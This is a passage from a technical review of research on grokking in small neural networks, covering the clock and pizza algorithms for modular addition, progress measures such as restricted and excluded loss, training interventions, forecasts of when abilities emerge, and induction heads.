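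Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition mod 59. In some, they fixed the attention weights so that every token counted equally. They concluded that these networks used the "pizza" algorithm and that networks with ordinary, learned attention used the "clock" algorithm. Their main comparison used one network of each kind.

| Test | Fixed attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
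| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left in the embedding | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the vector for a has the same effect on the logits as an identical change to the vector for b. In the pizza algorithm, the two effects must match because the network first averages the vectors. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. It is low in the pizza algorithm because the difference determines most of the logit's variation.

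When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. Accuracy fell to 33%. The full network makes up for a single circle's low accuracy by combining several circles, including three fainter ones at double the frequencies of the main three. Two numbers that are nearly opposite on a main circle are close together on the one with double its frequency.

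This may explain why the mainline model's embedding contains frequency 31, which is largely unused. Doubling the key frequency 41 gives 82, which produces the same waves as 31 mod 113. The match could also be chance, since five of the 51 non-key frequencies are doubles of a key frequency in this way.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention partway between fixed and learned. As attention became more learned, the networks switched sharply from the pizza method to the clock method, and wider networks needed more learned attention before they switched. Some networks appeared to use both methods, at different frequencies. Many fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had clean circles in their embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others had lines or more complicated curves, which the team did not explain.

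### Neurons as a numerical integral

Zhong and colleagues checked the angle-doubling step by running every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how the neurons double the angle in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They trained 151 fixed-attention networks on the same task and found that each neuron mostly works at one frequency, with a phase φ that sets which midpoint angles it responds to. The neuron's effect on the answers has a phase of almost exactly 2φ.

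A neuron with phase φ therefore contributes about ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) to the logit for c, multiplied by a factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| that is the same for all neurons at a given frequency. The phases are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area, as φ goes once round the circle, is ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the required wave.

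In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the neurons' sum differed from the integral by 3–5%, depending on the frequency. They also calculated an upper bound on the error from the weights alone, without running the inputs. The bound was 48–70%, so the explanation constrains what the neurons can do, but much more loosely than the measured error suggests. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. In those 100 networks, the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. The account is well supported for most of the networks, but about a third did not fit it cleanly.

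### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that clock and pizza are two versions of one algorithm, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Numbers that share a remainder form a coset.

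A prime modulus such as 113 has no useful cosets, so the paper defines approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that fall close together on a wave of a given frequency. At frequency 14 in the mainline model, 7, 15 and 23 belong to one approximate coset, so 15 and 23 scored almost as well as the right answer, 7, in the worked sum. Each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and several frequencies together leave only one candidate.

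The evidence covers a wide range of training settings. In these, the researchers replaced every first-layer neuron with the sum of a simple wave in *a* and another in *b*, and the networks still got every answer right. Networks trained mod 66, which does have exact cosets, favoured the frequencies that produce them. But the account is too general to show how a network multiplies. Any network whose logits are a sum of a few cosines narrows down the answer in this way, and the paper acknowledges that the underlying circuits can be very different.

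Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the clock does not occur naturally. They examined all the neurons of one frequency together, just before ReLU. At this stage, input pairs (a, b) with the same sum should land on the same point of a circle in a clock, whereas in a pizza the pairs fill a disc. They found the disc with both kinds of attention, even in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. They also proved that the disc follows if each neuron responds to a and b with the same phase. Most neurons in hundreds of trained networks came close to meeting this condition.

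Their own statistics show that the two kinds of network still differ. They measured the distance between the distributions of several properties, and they describe the difference in gradient symmetricity between fixed and learned attention as very strong. They also found a few neurons in the learned-attention networks that already receive waves in a + b, so attention has done some multiplying before the ReLU. Most plausibly, these networks combine the pizza algorithm's averaging with a little of the clock algorithm's multiplication. The mainline model also multiplies in both its attention and its neurons.

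### Restricted loss in a pizza network

Suppose a network's logits at one frequency k are exactly |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)). Let x stand for w(a−b), the angle between the hands for a and b. The absolute value is a sum of waves in x:

|cos(x/2)| = 2/π + (4/π)(cos x/3 − cos 2x/15 + cos 3x/35 − …)

≈ 0.637 + 0.424 cos x − 0.085 cos 2x + …

Multiplying each term by cos(w(a+b−c)) gives the waves in the logits. For the second term, the product is

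cos x × cos(w(a+b−c)) = ½ cos(w(2a−c)) + ½ cos(w(2b−c)).

These waves have frequency 2k, and each depends on only one of the two inputs. The table shows how much of the logits' energy, meaning their average squared size, comes from each term.

| Term | Waves in the logits | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.637 | Frequency k in a + b | 81.1% |
| 0.424 cos x | Frequency 2k in a alone and in b alone | 18.0% |
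| −0.085 cos 2x | Products of frequencies 3k and k | 0.7% |
| All later terms | Products of higher frequencies | 0.2% |

Restricted loss keeps the first row and discards the rest, unless 2k is also a key frequency. The clock formula should therefore explain about 81% of the logits of a network that implements the pizza algorithm perfectly, and Zhong and colleagues measured about 75% in a real pizza network. A researcher who thought this network used the clock algorithm would still find the right key frequencies, and could expect restricted loss to fall as the network learned the pizza algorithm.

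The curve would look too good, though. The next table shows the factor that multiplies cos(w(a+b−c)), which sets how far the right answer leads.

| Angle between the hands | Pizza | Only the a + b part kept | Pizza with the cos x term cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 120° | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 180° | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.42 |

Restricting the logits gives the correct answer the same lead for every pair of inputs, including pairs nearly opposite each other on the circle, which the network may get wrong. When only one circle was left, the network of Zhong and colleagues got only a third of the sums right, yet its restricted logits could be right on all of them. Restricted loss removes the noise from memorization, as intended, but in a network that uses the pizza algorithm it also hides a fault in the way the network generalizes.

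Yip and colleagues found that the logits of their full pizza network fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with 98% of the variance explained against 86%. The last column of the table accounts for this puzzle. Most neurons also carry a weaker wave at double their main frequency, and its effect on the logits is proportional to −cos x × cos(w(a+b−c)). This has the same form as the second term of the expansion but the opposite sign. If it cancelled that term completely, the share of energy in a + b would rise from 81% to 98.9%, and nearly opposite pairs would regain a lead.

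The 95% fit in the mainline model therefore rules out a pure pizza algorithm, which could not get much above 81%, but not a pizza algorithm with this correction. The evidence that the model multiplies in its attention heads has to come from its internals.

Excluded loss also remains a useful measure if the network uses the pizza algorithm. Removing the key waves from a pure pizza leaves a factor of |cos(x/2)| − 0.637, where x is the angle between the hands. This factor is positive for angles up to 101° and negative beyond that. With one frequency, the right answer would still have the highest logit on about 56% of pairs and the lowest on the rest. The confident errors on those other pairs would make excluded loss rise, as it should. Accuracy would be misleading here, because it would stay above half even after the removal of waves thought to be essential.

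### Other groups

The dispute over how networks combine rearrangements is a second test of whether the measures work only if the proposed mechanism is right. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that these networks multiply matrices and then score each answer by a trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Fourier multiplication algorithm is a special case of this method.

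They defined restricted and excluded loss with these traces instead of waves. For rearrangements of five objects, training again went through memorization, circuit formation and cleanup, though the phases partly overlapped. Restricted loss again began to fall before test loss. In a separate run, the network grokked in two stages because it learned two kinds of matrix at different times. The table shows some of their results at the end of training, each averaged over four networks.

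| Task | Network | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition mod 113 | No attention | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0069 | 5.95 |
| Addition mod 113 | Transformer | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.021 | 9.42 |
| Rearranging five objects | No attention | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 11.7 |
| Rearranging five objects | Transformer | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 17.8 |

Stander and colleagues dispute that the network computes matrix products, yet on the rearrangement task restricted loss is far below test loss, as expected if the measure has isolated the general solution. On addition, where the account of the algorithm has better support, restricted loss is hundreds to tens of thousands of times higher than test loss. This may be because the lists of key frequencies missed some weak ones, or because one poor network dominates the average.

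Stander and colleagues explained why the measure works even if the network doesn't use the matrices. In their account, the network in effect counts the cosets that contain both the true result and a candidate answer. They proved that this count correlates with the trace that Chughtai and colleagues had predicted, so both mechanisms produce much the same pattern in the logits. Wu and colleagues connected the two accounts by showing that the matrices permute a small set of vectors in the weights. For one common type of matrix, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which the matrices permute just as the task permutes the five objects.

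### What "mechanistic" requires

A system without neurons can produce the same solution. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues studied kernel machines, which make predictions by comparing a new input with the training examples, in *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024). They repeatedly fitted a kernel machine exactly to the training data, then reweighted its inputs to emphasize those that most affected its predictions. Training loss was zero at every round, but test accuracy on modular addition stayed near zero for several rounds before jumping to 100%. Their theoretical analysis indicates that the final system carries out the Fourier multiplication algorithm, although it has no attention or ReLU and does not learn by gradient descent.

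Restricted and excluded loss are mechanistic in a limited sense. Nanda and colleagues used their account of the mechanism to choose which waves to keep, but the losses depend only on the logits. The right pattern in the logits is enough to show that a general solution is growing while test loss stays flat, and that the network relies less and less on memorized answers. Both conclusions would hold even if the mainline model mostly used the Pizza algorithm.

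Other conclusions depend on which mechanism the network uses. Only the pizza account predicts that a half-formed network will perform poorly on nearly opposite numbers. The place to intervene also differs between the accounts, since fixing the attention weights would remove the clock's multiplication but leave the pizza's averaging intact. An argument that the general circuit prevails because it needs smaller weights also depends on which circuit it is.

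When the circuit appears to form can also depend on the account of the algorithm. Stander and colleagues measured how much each neuron's input varies within cosets relative to its overall variation. One neuron's score on this measure fell from 2.96 at step 100,000 to below 10⁻⁵ at step 130,000. In a typical network, the median score dropped sharply only as held-out loss approached a small value. In the networks of Chughtai and colleagues, by contrast, restricted loss started to fall before generalization. These findings are compatible because a circuit can produce the right pattern in the logits while its neurons are still imprecise.

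## Whether the internal change comes first and causes the visible one

Nanda and colleagues wanted measures that change before a network generalizes and are causally linked to generalization. Saved checkpoints can show what changes first, but finding a cause requires altering something during training.

### How far ahead the measures move

In the mainline model, restricted loss starts to fall soon after epoch 1,400, but test loss does not start to fall until around epoch 9,400. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) measured restricted and excluded loss in many more runs of a similar network. They trained 30 one-layer transformers on addition mod 97, and 29 reached 95% test accuracy within 25,000 steps.

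They also tracked effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a weight matrix uses. Each direction has a strength, called a singular value. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the strengths as shares of their total, the effective rank is e raised to the power −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ. A matrix with ten equally strong directions has an effective rank of 10, and the effective rank falls as a few directions come to dominate. The table gives average timings for the 29 runs, with effective rank measured on the matrix that feeds the neurons.

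| Event | Steps from 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Network has memorized the training pairs | At least 6,250 before |
| Restricted loss is halfway down | 1,966 before |
| Effective rank begins its main fall | 1,888 before |
| Excluded loss is halfway up | 1,026 before |
| Effective rank falls fastest | 905 after |

Restricted loss falls well before test accuracy finishes rising, but not before accuracy starts to rise. Three thousand steps before test accuracy reached 95%, it already averaged 16%, compared with about 1% for guessing. Restricted loss at that point was 2.09, less than half the loss of a uniform guess.

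Effective rank starts to fall before test accuracy reaches 95% and falls fastest afterward, so whether it changes first depends on which point of the curve one picks. But in 28 of the 29 runs, even the start of the fall came after test accuracy had passed 10%, so effective rank gave almost no warning. The runs reached 95% between steps 6,500 and 21,000, and the steepest fall came a similar number of steps later (the correlation between the two times was 0.99). Every run had memorized its training pairs by step 250, so the timing of the fall is tied to generalization rather than memorization.

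On another task, restricted loss has almost no lead over test loss. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang trained networks on parity matching, which means deciding whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity (both odd or both even). Restricted loss here is computed from only the part of the network's output that follows the checkerboard pattern of right answers. In the four runs they checked, it stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss. They took measurements every 25 epochs, so this lead is about two measurements long.

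The difference probably comes from what happens during the plateau. Restricted loss can fall early if a general method is already working but memorized answers outweigh it in the output, as in the mainline model. In the parity-matching networks, the checkerboard pattern was nearly absent from the last hidden layer until around the time of generalization, so removing the memorized part of the output before then revealed nothing.

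### Learning under a flat loss

The order of events can also depend on how researchers read the network. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on 80% of the sums mod 31. Before starting these runs, they chose a window from update 4,500 to update 12,000. Within it, every network got all its training pairs right at every update, and training loss varied by less than 8%. Held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%.

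Training loss was about 1.5 in this window, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 22% for the right answer. That is high enough for the right answer to rank first among 31, and the loss can stay at that level while the network changes its method. The training rule makes such a change easier because each update moves the weights by a fixed distance, however small the gradient is.

Two measures showed the change. The first is the Fourier fraction, which they calculate as follows:

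1. Record the output of every hidden neuron on all 31 × 31 pairs, and subtract each neuron's average.
2. For each neuron, average the result over all pairs with the same sum. This leaves only the part that depends on a + b.
3. Add up the squares of this part over all neurons and pairs, and divide by the same total for the full outputs from step 1.

The fraction is 1 if every neuron's output depends only on the sum, and 0 if no neuron has any such part. A useful network can be well below 1. For example, a neuron that squares cos x + cos y, where x and y are the angles for a and b, produces

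1 + cos(x+y) + cos(x−y) + ½ cos 2x + ½ cos 2y.

Only cos(x+y) depends on the sum, and it has 40% of the energy after the constant is removed. In the 20 networks, the fraction rose from about 0.02, roughly the level for random features, to about 0.12. The fraction can rise because the useful part has grown or because the rest has shrunk.

For the other measure, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted a new output layer to the hidden neurons at each saved checkpoint, using only the training pairs. They never put this layer into the network. It reached 90% held-out accuracy by update 6,500 in every run, while the network itself reached 90% no earlier than update 9,631. The hidden neurons therefore contained the information needed for 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer could use it to reach that level.

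In transformers the order reversed. On addition mod 113, with a design like the mainline model's, the refitted layer reached 50% accuracy about 1,200 updates after the network did. The refit weighted all 56 frequencies equally, but the network used only 7 to 13 of them. When the team restricted the refit to the eight frequencies strongest on the training pairs, it reached 50% about 700 updates before the network. The network's own logits, restricted to the same eight frequencies, led by about as much, so most of this lead comes from filtering out memorized answers, as in restricted loss, rather than from fitting a better output layer.

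The flat loss is also not typical. In networks with one hidden layer trained on larger moduli, from 47 to 101, none of 30 runs met the team's strict test for learning under a flat loss. Their result proves that a network can learn while its training loss is flat, but not that this usually happens.

In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) applied the same measure to the same networks twice, changing only the order in which the answers were listed. The measure averages each neuron's output over all inputs with the same answer, finds the strongest wave in the result, and counts how many neurons share it. For multiplication mod 97, the waves are regular only if the answers are listed by exponent, as in the discrete-logarithm method. In that order, the measure first crossed its threshold an average of 1,745 steps before the network generalized. In the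 ordinary order 1, 2, 3, it first crossed an average of 789 steps after generalization in 19 of the 20 networks and never crossed in the other.

### Why a lead is weak evidence

Sivasankar's other result is a reason for caution about any measure that changes before grokking. In all 179 of his runs that grokked, the network memorized its training data before it generalized. On average, memorization also came before any signal from his measure. Anything that changes while a network memorizes will therefore change before grokking, even if it is unrelated to the method the network later uses to generalize.

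Runs that never generalize help show whether an internal change is specific to grokking. Mehendale and Chopra tested the inverse participation ratio, which measures how far the network's weights concentrate on single frequencies. It rose before generalization in nearly every transformer that grokked, but also in all seven that memorized and never grokked. Effective rank distinguished the two groups better. After step 4,000, it fell by about 60% in the networks that grokked and by 15–23% in the others. Before then, it fell in both groups because weight decay was shrinking the random starting weights.

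*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) compares two other properties that researchers have linked to generalization. Neural collapse occurs when a network's internal representations of examples from the same class cluster together. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Both properties changed sharply when the network generalized, but neural collapse had already begun during memorization. Despite this earlier start, the paper concludes that generalization requires flatness but not neural collapse.

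### What removing a circuit proves

Ablations give causal evidence that the finished mainline model depends on the key waves for its answers, and excluded loss shows this dependence growing during training. But ablations cannot show how training would have gone if those waves had grown sooner, later or not at all.

The mainline model generalizes by using the circuit, so it could not generalize without that circuit or something equivalent. It is harder to tell what determines when the model generalizes. The timing might depend on the circuit growing, the memorized answers fading, or something that drives both.

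Inspecting a network only after training can be misleading about how it changed during training. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) tested a hypothesis suggested by the trained network, that computation moves from the neurons to the attention heads as the network learns. Measurements during training showed a change in the opposite direction.

To test whether something causes grokking, an intervention also has to change it. Sivasankar claimed in an earlier version of his paper that agreement between neurons causes grokking, but he withdrew the claim because the intervention behind it had never altered that agreement. He notes that in one earlier run on modular addition, removing the layer he measures reduced accuracy by only 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component reduced it by at least 88. The agreement he measured may accompany the main computation without being part of it.

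### Short changes in weight decay

In their main experiment, Lin and Wang intervened during the plateau. They copied the complete training state at a chosen point, changed the copy's weight decay for 500 epochs, then restored the original value and continued training. They compared how long the copy and the untouched run took to generalize. Copies from the same point started out identical, so any difference in timing came from the change in weight decay.

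They used five increases and five decreases in weight decay at each starting point, and moved the starting point forward by 25 epochs at a time. Across 70 original runs, this gave 23,926 starting points and 239,260 copies. The changes were small. On parity matching, the normal weight decay was 5 and the largest change was 0.25. An extra 0.25 acting alone for 500 epochs would shrink the weights by about 12%.

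Early in the plateau, the size of a change in weight decay did not consistently predict its effect on when the model generalized. A larger increase could speed up generalization less than a smaller one, or delay it. From the middle of the plateau onwards, increasing weight decay made generalization happen earlier and decreasing it made generalization happen later, roughly in proportion to the size of the change. On parity matching, this pattern appeared while test accuracy was still at chance, about 4,000 epochs before it reached 90%.

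This lead is much longer than the 50 epochs for restricted loss, but the true gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because this lead is measured to 90% accuracy and the other to the first fall in test loss. The pulse response also cannot serve as a live warning, because a researcher has to train ten copies until they generalize to find out whether the effects are in order at epoch 5,000. For the same reason, the method gives no result for networks that never generalize, so it cannot give false alarms in them.

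The choice of runs matters too:

| Task | Runs screened | Runs used |
|---|---|---|
| Parity matching | 1,000 | 30 |
| Sparse parity | 508 | 24 |
| Addition mod 67 | None | 16 |

Of the 1,000 parity-matching runs, 177 finished with test accuracy of at least 95%. Lin and Wang kept the 105 of these that had a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs and a sharp rise at the end. They used the first 30. A lead of 4,000 epochs is possible only in a run with a long plateau, so the screening favoured long leads. The screening probably did not create the pattern, because the unscreened runs on modular addition also showed it.

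Another possible objection is that later pulses have more orderly effects only because less training remains in which small differences can grow. To check this, Lin and Wang compared pulses that began only 500 epochs apart in three runs, and followed the copies for several thousand epochs. The copies with earlier pulses moved away from the original path, while those with later pulses stayed close to it. This makes the explanation less likely, though three runs are not many.

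They also examined whether a pulse changed the solution itself. They took the weights of the copy and of the original when each reached 95% test accuracy, and measured how much test loss rose along the straight line between them. After early pulses on parity matching, test loss often rose a lot, so the two networks had reached separate solutions. After late pulses it hardly rose. By then, weight decay could still change when the network generalized, but had little influence on which solution it found.

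These experiments establish that weight decay affects the timing of generalization during the plateau. They do not show whether it does this by speeding up the growth of the general method, the removal of memorized answers, or both.

### Imposing low rank

If a falling rank caused grokking, giving a network low-rank matrices from the start should help. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by writing a weight matrix as the product of two thinner ones, which limits its rank to the width they share. Splitting a matrix in two affects training even without a rank limit, so they compared each limited network with a control that was split but had no limit. Each cell of the table shows how many of five runs grokked and their average time to 95% test accuracy.

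| Rank limit | Matrix feeding the neurons | Embedding matrix |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (control) | 5 runs, 14,100 steps | 5 runs, 18,050 steps |
| 32 | 5 runs, 14,350 steps | 1 run, 15,750 steps |
| 24 | 4 runs, 16,312 steps | 4 runs, 16,312 steps |
| 16 | 3 runs, 16,417 steps | None |
| 8 | 1 run, 12,500 steps | None |

The finished solution needs only about 13 directions in the first matrix and 8 in the embedding, so most of these limits left enough room for it, but they didn't help. A limit of 32 on the first matrix made almost no difference, and tighter limits made grokking later or less likely. On the embedding, 15 of 20 runs with a limit failed. Some of the averages look fast only because they exclude failed runs, and with five runs per cell the exact figures are uncertain. For example, a limit of 24 on the embedding did better than a limit of 32.

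In a simpler network with no attention heads, splitting the first matrix without limiting its rank cut the time to generalize from 12,483 steps to 1,667. With the rank limited to 32, the split network took 4,133 steps. That is about three times faster than the ordinary network, but slower than the control, which was split with no rank limit. Without this control, the speed-up would have been wrongly credited to low rank.

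Mehendale and Chopra conclude that the fall in rank is a sign of grokking, not its cause. Their evidence is good against the idea that grokking is delayed until the rank is low. It is weaker against the idea that compression helps complete a change already under way, because limiting the rank from the start of training also restricts the network's search for a solution. Testing this second idea would require preventing compression when it normally happens.

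*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* reports an experiment of this kind on the network's activity instead of its weights. Spectral entropy measures how evenly that activity is spread over the available directions. In all ten ordinary runs, it fell below a threshold before the network generalized, on average 1,020 steps earlier. The team then kept the entropy from falling by mixing the network's internal representations during training. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps on average, or about 8,300 when they also kept the weight norm on its usual course.

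The delay suggests that concentration of activity is more than a by-product. But mixing the representations also disturbs the information they hold, which could slow learning by itself. Entropy also fell in simpler networks that never grokked, so falling entropy is not enough to produce generalization. The paper does not claim to have fully established a cause.

### Building in some of the structure

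A researcher who knows what a network will eventually learn can try to make it easier to learn. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) limited the size of a transformer's logits and forced its internal vectors to have length 1. The vectors therefore lie on a high-dimensional sphere, and the network can store information only in their direction. A sphere suits the circles of the Fourier multiplication algorithm but does not build them in.

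On addition mod 113, ordinary transformers took about 54,000 epochs on average to generalize at the lower of two learning rates. Constrained transformers took about 2,400, with training and test accuracy rising together, and needed no weight decay. They still used waves, since keeping only the five strongest frequencies in the logits preserved over 99% of test accuracy. Limiting only the logits did not remove the delay in generalization.

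The same constraint failed on a different task, which was to combine rearrangements of five objects. Ordinary networks generalized in 8 of 10 runs, while the constrained ones memorized the training data and did not generalize within 100,000 epochs. The constraint therefore helps on a task whose solution fits it, but not on every task.

Yildirim also replaced learned attention with equal attention to every token. All ten otherwise ordinary networks with this change reached 100% test accuracy on addition without the long plateau. Like the fixed-attention networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, these networks generalized without multiplication in the attention heads.

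Neither change acts directly on the key waves. A third experiment came closer by filling ten dimensions of the embedding with sines and cosines at five frequencies before training. In networks that already had the spherical constraint and used weight decay, this cut the average from 2,400 epochs to 2,120 at the lower learning rate, a small gain given the spread between runs, and from 1,560 to 800 at the higher rate. At the lower rate, the ready-made waves therefore made much less difference than the constraint did, but the networks with the constraint had little delay left to remove. A more informative test would be to give the same waves to an ordinary transformer with a delay of 54,000 epochs.

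### Changing the learning rule

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager and colleagues altered the rule that turns errors into weight changes. Their standard network, trained on addition mod 31, has 256 neurons in its first hidden layer. When the network had just memorized the training pairs, nearly all of these neurons had a similar influence on the next layer. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, the influence had concentrated in the equivalent of about 150 to 170 neurons, and this number changed little afterwards. Someone who looked only at this network could take the concentration for a progress measure, and perhaps for a cause of the rise in test accuracy.

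The team then rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received an equal learning signal. These networks ended with the equivalent of 254 active neurons out of 256. They learned the same Fourier-based method and reached 97.6% test accuracy, compared with 99.8% for the standard network. Concentration is therefore not necessary for generalization. It comes from how the standard rule distributes the learning signal, and happens to occur while the network is learning to generalize.

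Networks trained with two other rules memorized the training data, but their test accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. The rules were feedback alignment, which sends errors backwards through fixed random connections, and a rule that uses only the sign of each gradient.

To find out why, Sager and colleagues added an extra push to each weight update, at right angles to the gradient. The network grokked when the push took a new direction at every step, and also when the direction was fixed but the push faded as training loss fell. It only memorized when the direction was fixed and the push did not fade.

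Their explanation is that weight decay normally removes weight that has no effect on the training answers, but a constant push keeps that weight in place. The amount left at the end of training averaged between 5.3 and 8.5 for the rules that grokked and between 26 and 135 for those that did not. Among runs with the same rule, however, the amount did not predict which runs would generalize.

Of these interventions, this one comes closest to blocking cleanup, and the result fits Nanda and colleagues' account. But cleanup may not have been the only thing missing, because the constant push may also have kept the general circuit from forming. Measuring restricted loss in the networks that only memorized could distinguish the two cases. It would be low if a working circuit was present but masked by the leftover weight, and high if the circuit had never formed.

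## Forecasting when an ability will appear

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not use restricted and excluded loss to predict when the mainline model would generalize, and they left that problem to future work. Researchers have since found many signals that come before grokking, but an early signal alone is not enough to forecast when grokking will happen.

### What a forecast has to state

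A signal that comes before generalization in every successful run can still give false alarms, and its lead may be 500 steps in one run and 50,000 in another. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, proposes stricter rules:

1. Researchers define the event beforehand, as an absolute score. Howe had tried using a fraction of each run's own best score, but a single outlier late in training could move the event.
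2. The forecaster sees only the run so far and can raise one alarm. The lead is the number of steps from the alarm to the event. A late alarm scores zero, and an event without an alarm is a miss.
3. The forecast gives an interval of steps in which the event should fall, and researchers check how often it does.
4. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the ability in which the alarm goes off.
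5. Researchers fix every threshold before the test runs exist.

The fourth rule requires runs that fail. Some of these would have succeeded with more training, so an alarm in them may be right but unconfirmed. Others have settled on a wrong solution. A researcher can also build runs in which the ability cannot form, for example by removing the training data that teach it, so any alarm in those runs is certainly false.

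Earlier work on predicting grokking met only some of these conditions. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) wanted to save computing time by stopping unpromising runs early. They trained small transformers with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and measured how strongly the training loss oscillated in the first 400 steps. The combinations with strong oscillations tended to have high held-out accuracy after 10,000 steps.

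This signal concerns whether a run will generalize and doesn't predict when. It may also add little to what can be predicted from the learning rate and weight decay alone, since the compared runs differed in those settings. High learning rates could increase the oscillations without producing grokking.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) reports a signal that can rise long before grokking. To measure it, Xu takes two small batches of training data, A and B, and updates the network from the same weights in both orders, A then B and B then A. The signal is the distance between the two resulting sets of weights, divided by the sizes of the two updates. On a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, 12 of 13 runs grokked, and the signal rose before grokking in 11 of those 12.

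Across those 11 runs, the lead was close to 0.149 × t^1.18, where t is the step at which the network generalizes. Someone watching a run knows when the signal rose and must solve for t, but the formula often gives two solutions. A signal at step 1,000, for example, is consistent with generalization near step 2,600 or near step 33,000. The learning rate would help to choose between them, since the slow runs had low rates. When t is above about 39,000, the formula places the signal before the start of training, yet the slowest run took about 115,000 steps to generalize. A close fit between lead and grokking time is therefore not enough to forecast when a network will generalize.

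### Forecasts of grokking

Howe applied the stricter rules to 466 existing runs. Some were transformers trained on modular arithmetic, and the others were simpler networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. Many included interventions that changed the time to grokking by a factor of up to about 100.

On the digit task, a forecaster that combined several internal measures worked well on new runs similar to those it was fitted to. It predicted the ability a median of 10,400 steps before it appeared, or 60% of the delay, and gave no false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. It failed when Howe fitted it to ordinary runs and tested it on runs with interventions. One of the measures that had suppressed false alarms was the weight norm, which the interventions controlled directly.

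A measure of internal structure on its own still gave leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps in those runs, but it was prone to false alarms. Howe improved on this by accepting its alarms only when the weight norm was in a range that earlier experiments had shown to allow grokking. This rule kept a lead of 12,400 steps and missed no events. The range came from knowledge of the mechanism rather than from fitting it to these runs.

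On the arithmetic tasks, no forecaster kept the false-alarm rate within 5%. Blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before generalizing. This is a serious problem for progress measures, because modular arithmetic is the task whose solution researchers understand best.

*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) describes another experiment that shows how such a failure can happen. While transformers learned addition mod 97, a second objective rewarded them for representing certain groups of number pairs with similar internal vectors.

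| Pairs grouped by | Runs that generalized within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| Same sum, a + b | 22 of 30 |
| Same difference, a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Random assignment | 0 of 20 |

Differences are the wrong groups for addition, but a network needs the same waves to represent them. Random groups can only be memorized.

Every run that generalized had first shown a small degree of clustering among pairs with the same sum, at least 45% of the embedding's Fourier power in its eight strongest frequencies, or both. But an alarm set at 45% of Fourier power would also have gone off for a run that reached 54% and had stalled at 28% test accuracy when training ended. No run passed 80% without generalizing, but accuracy jumps as this share finishes rising, so an alarm set that high would give little warning.

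Howe thinks the stalled runs were only delayed and would have generalized eventually. If so, whether an alarm in such a run counts as false depends on how long one is willing to train.

### Induction heads and their precursor

Howe had more success with copying text that has already appeared, a skill that language models learn early. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the attention heads responsible. If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. This works for any A and B, including random tokens the model has never seen together.

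The circuit has two steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of B now records that A came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head starts from the new A and looks for a position that records A as its predecessor. It finds B and raises B's logit.

At least two layers are necessary because B and the second A share no information at first, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. The previous-token head is the precursor of copying, meaning the internal structure that forms earlier and that copying builds on.

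Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly in models with two or more layers. In their models this happened after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and it left a visible bump in the training loss. To measure how much a model gains from earlier text, they compared its loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. The difference grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 over the same period, then stayed there.

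The change made models better at completing the name "Dursleys" when it recurred in the opening of a Harry Potter book, but worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

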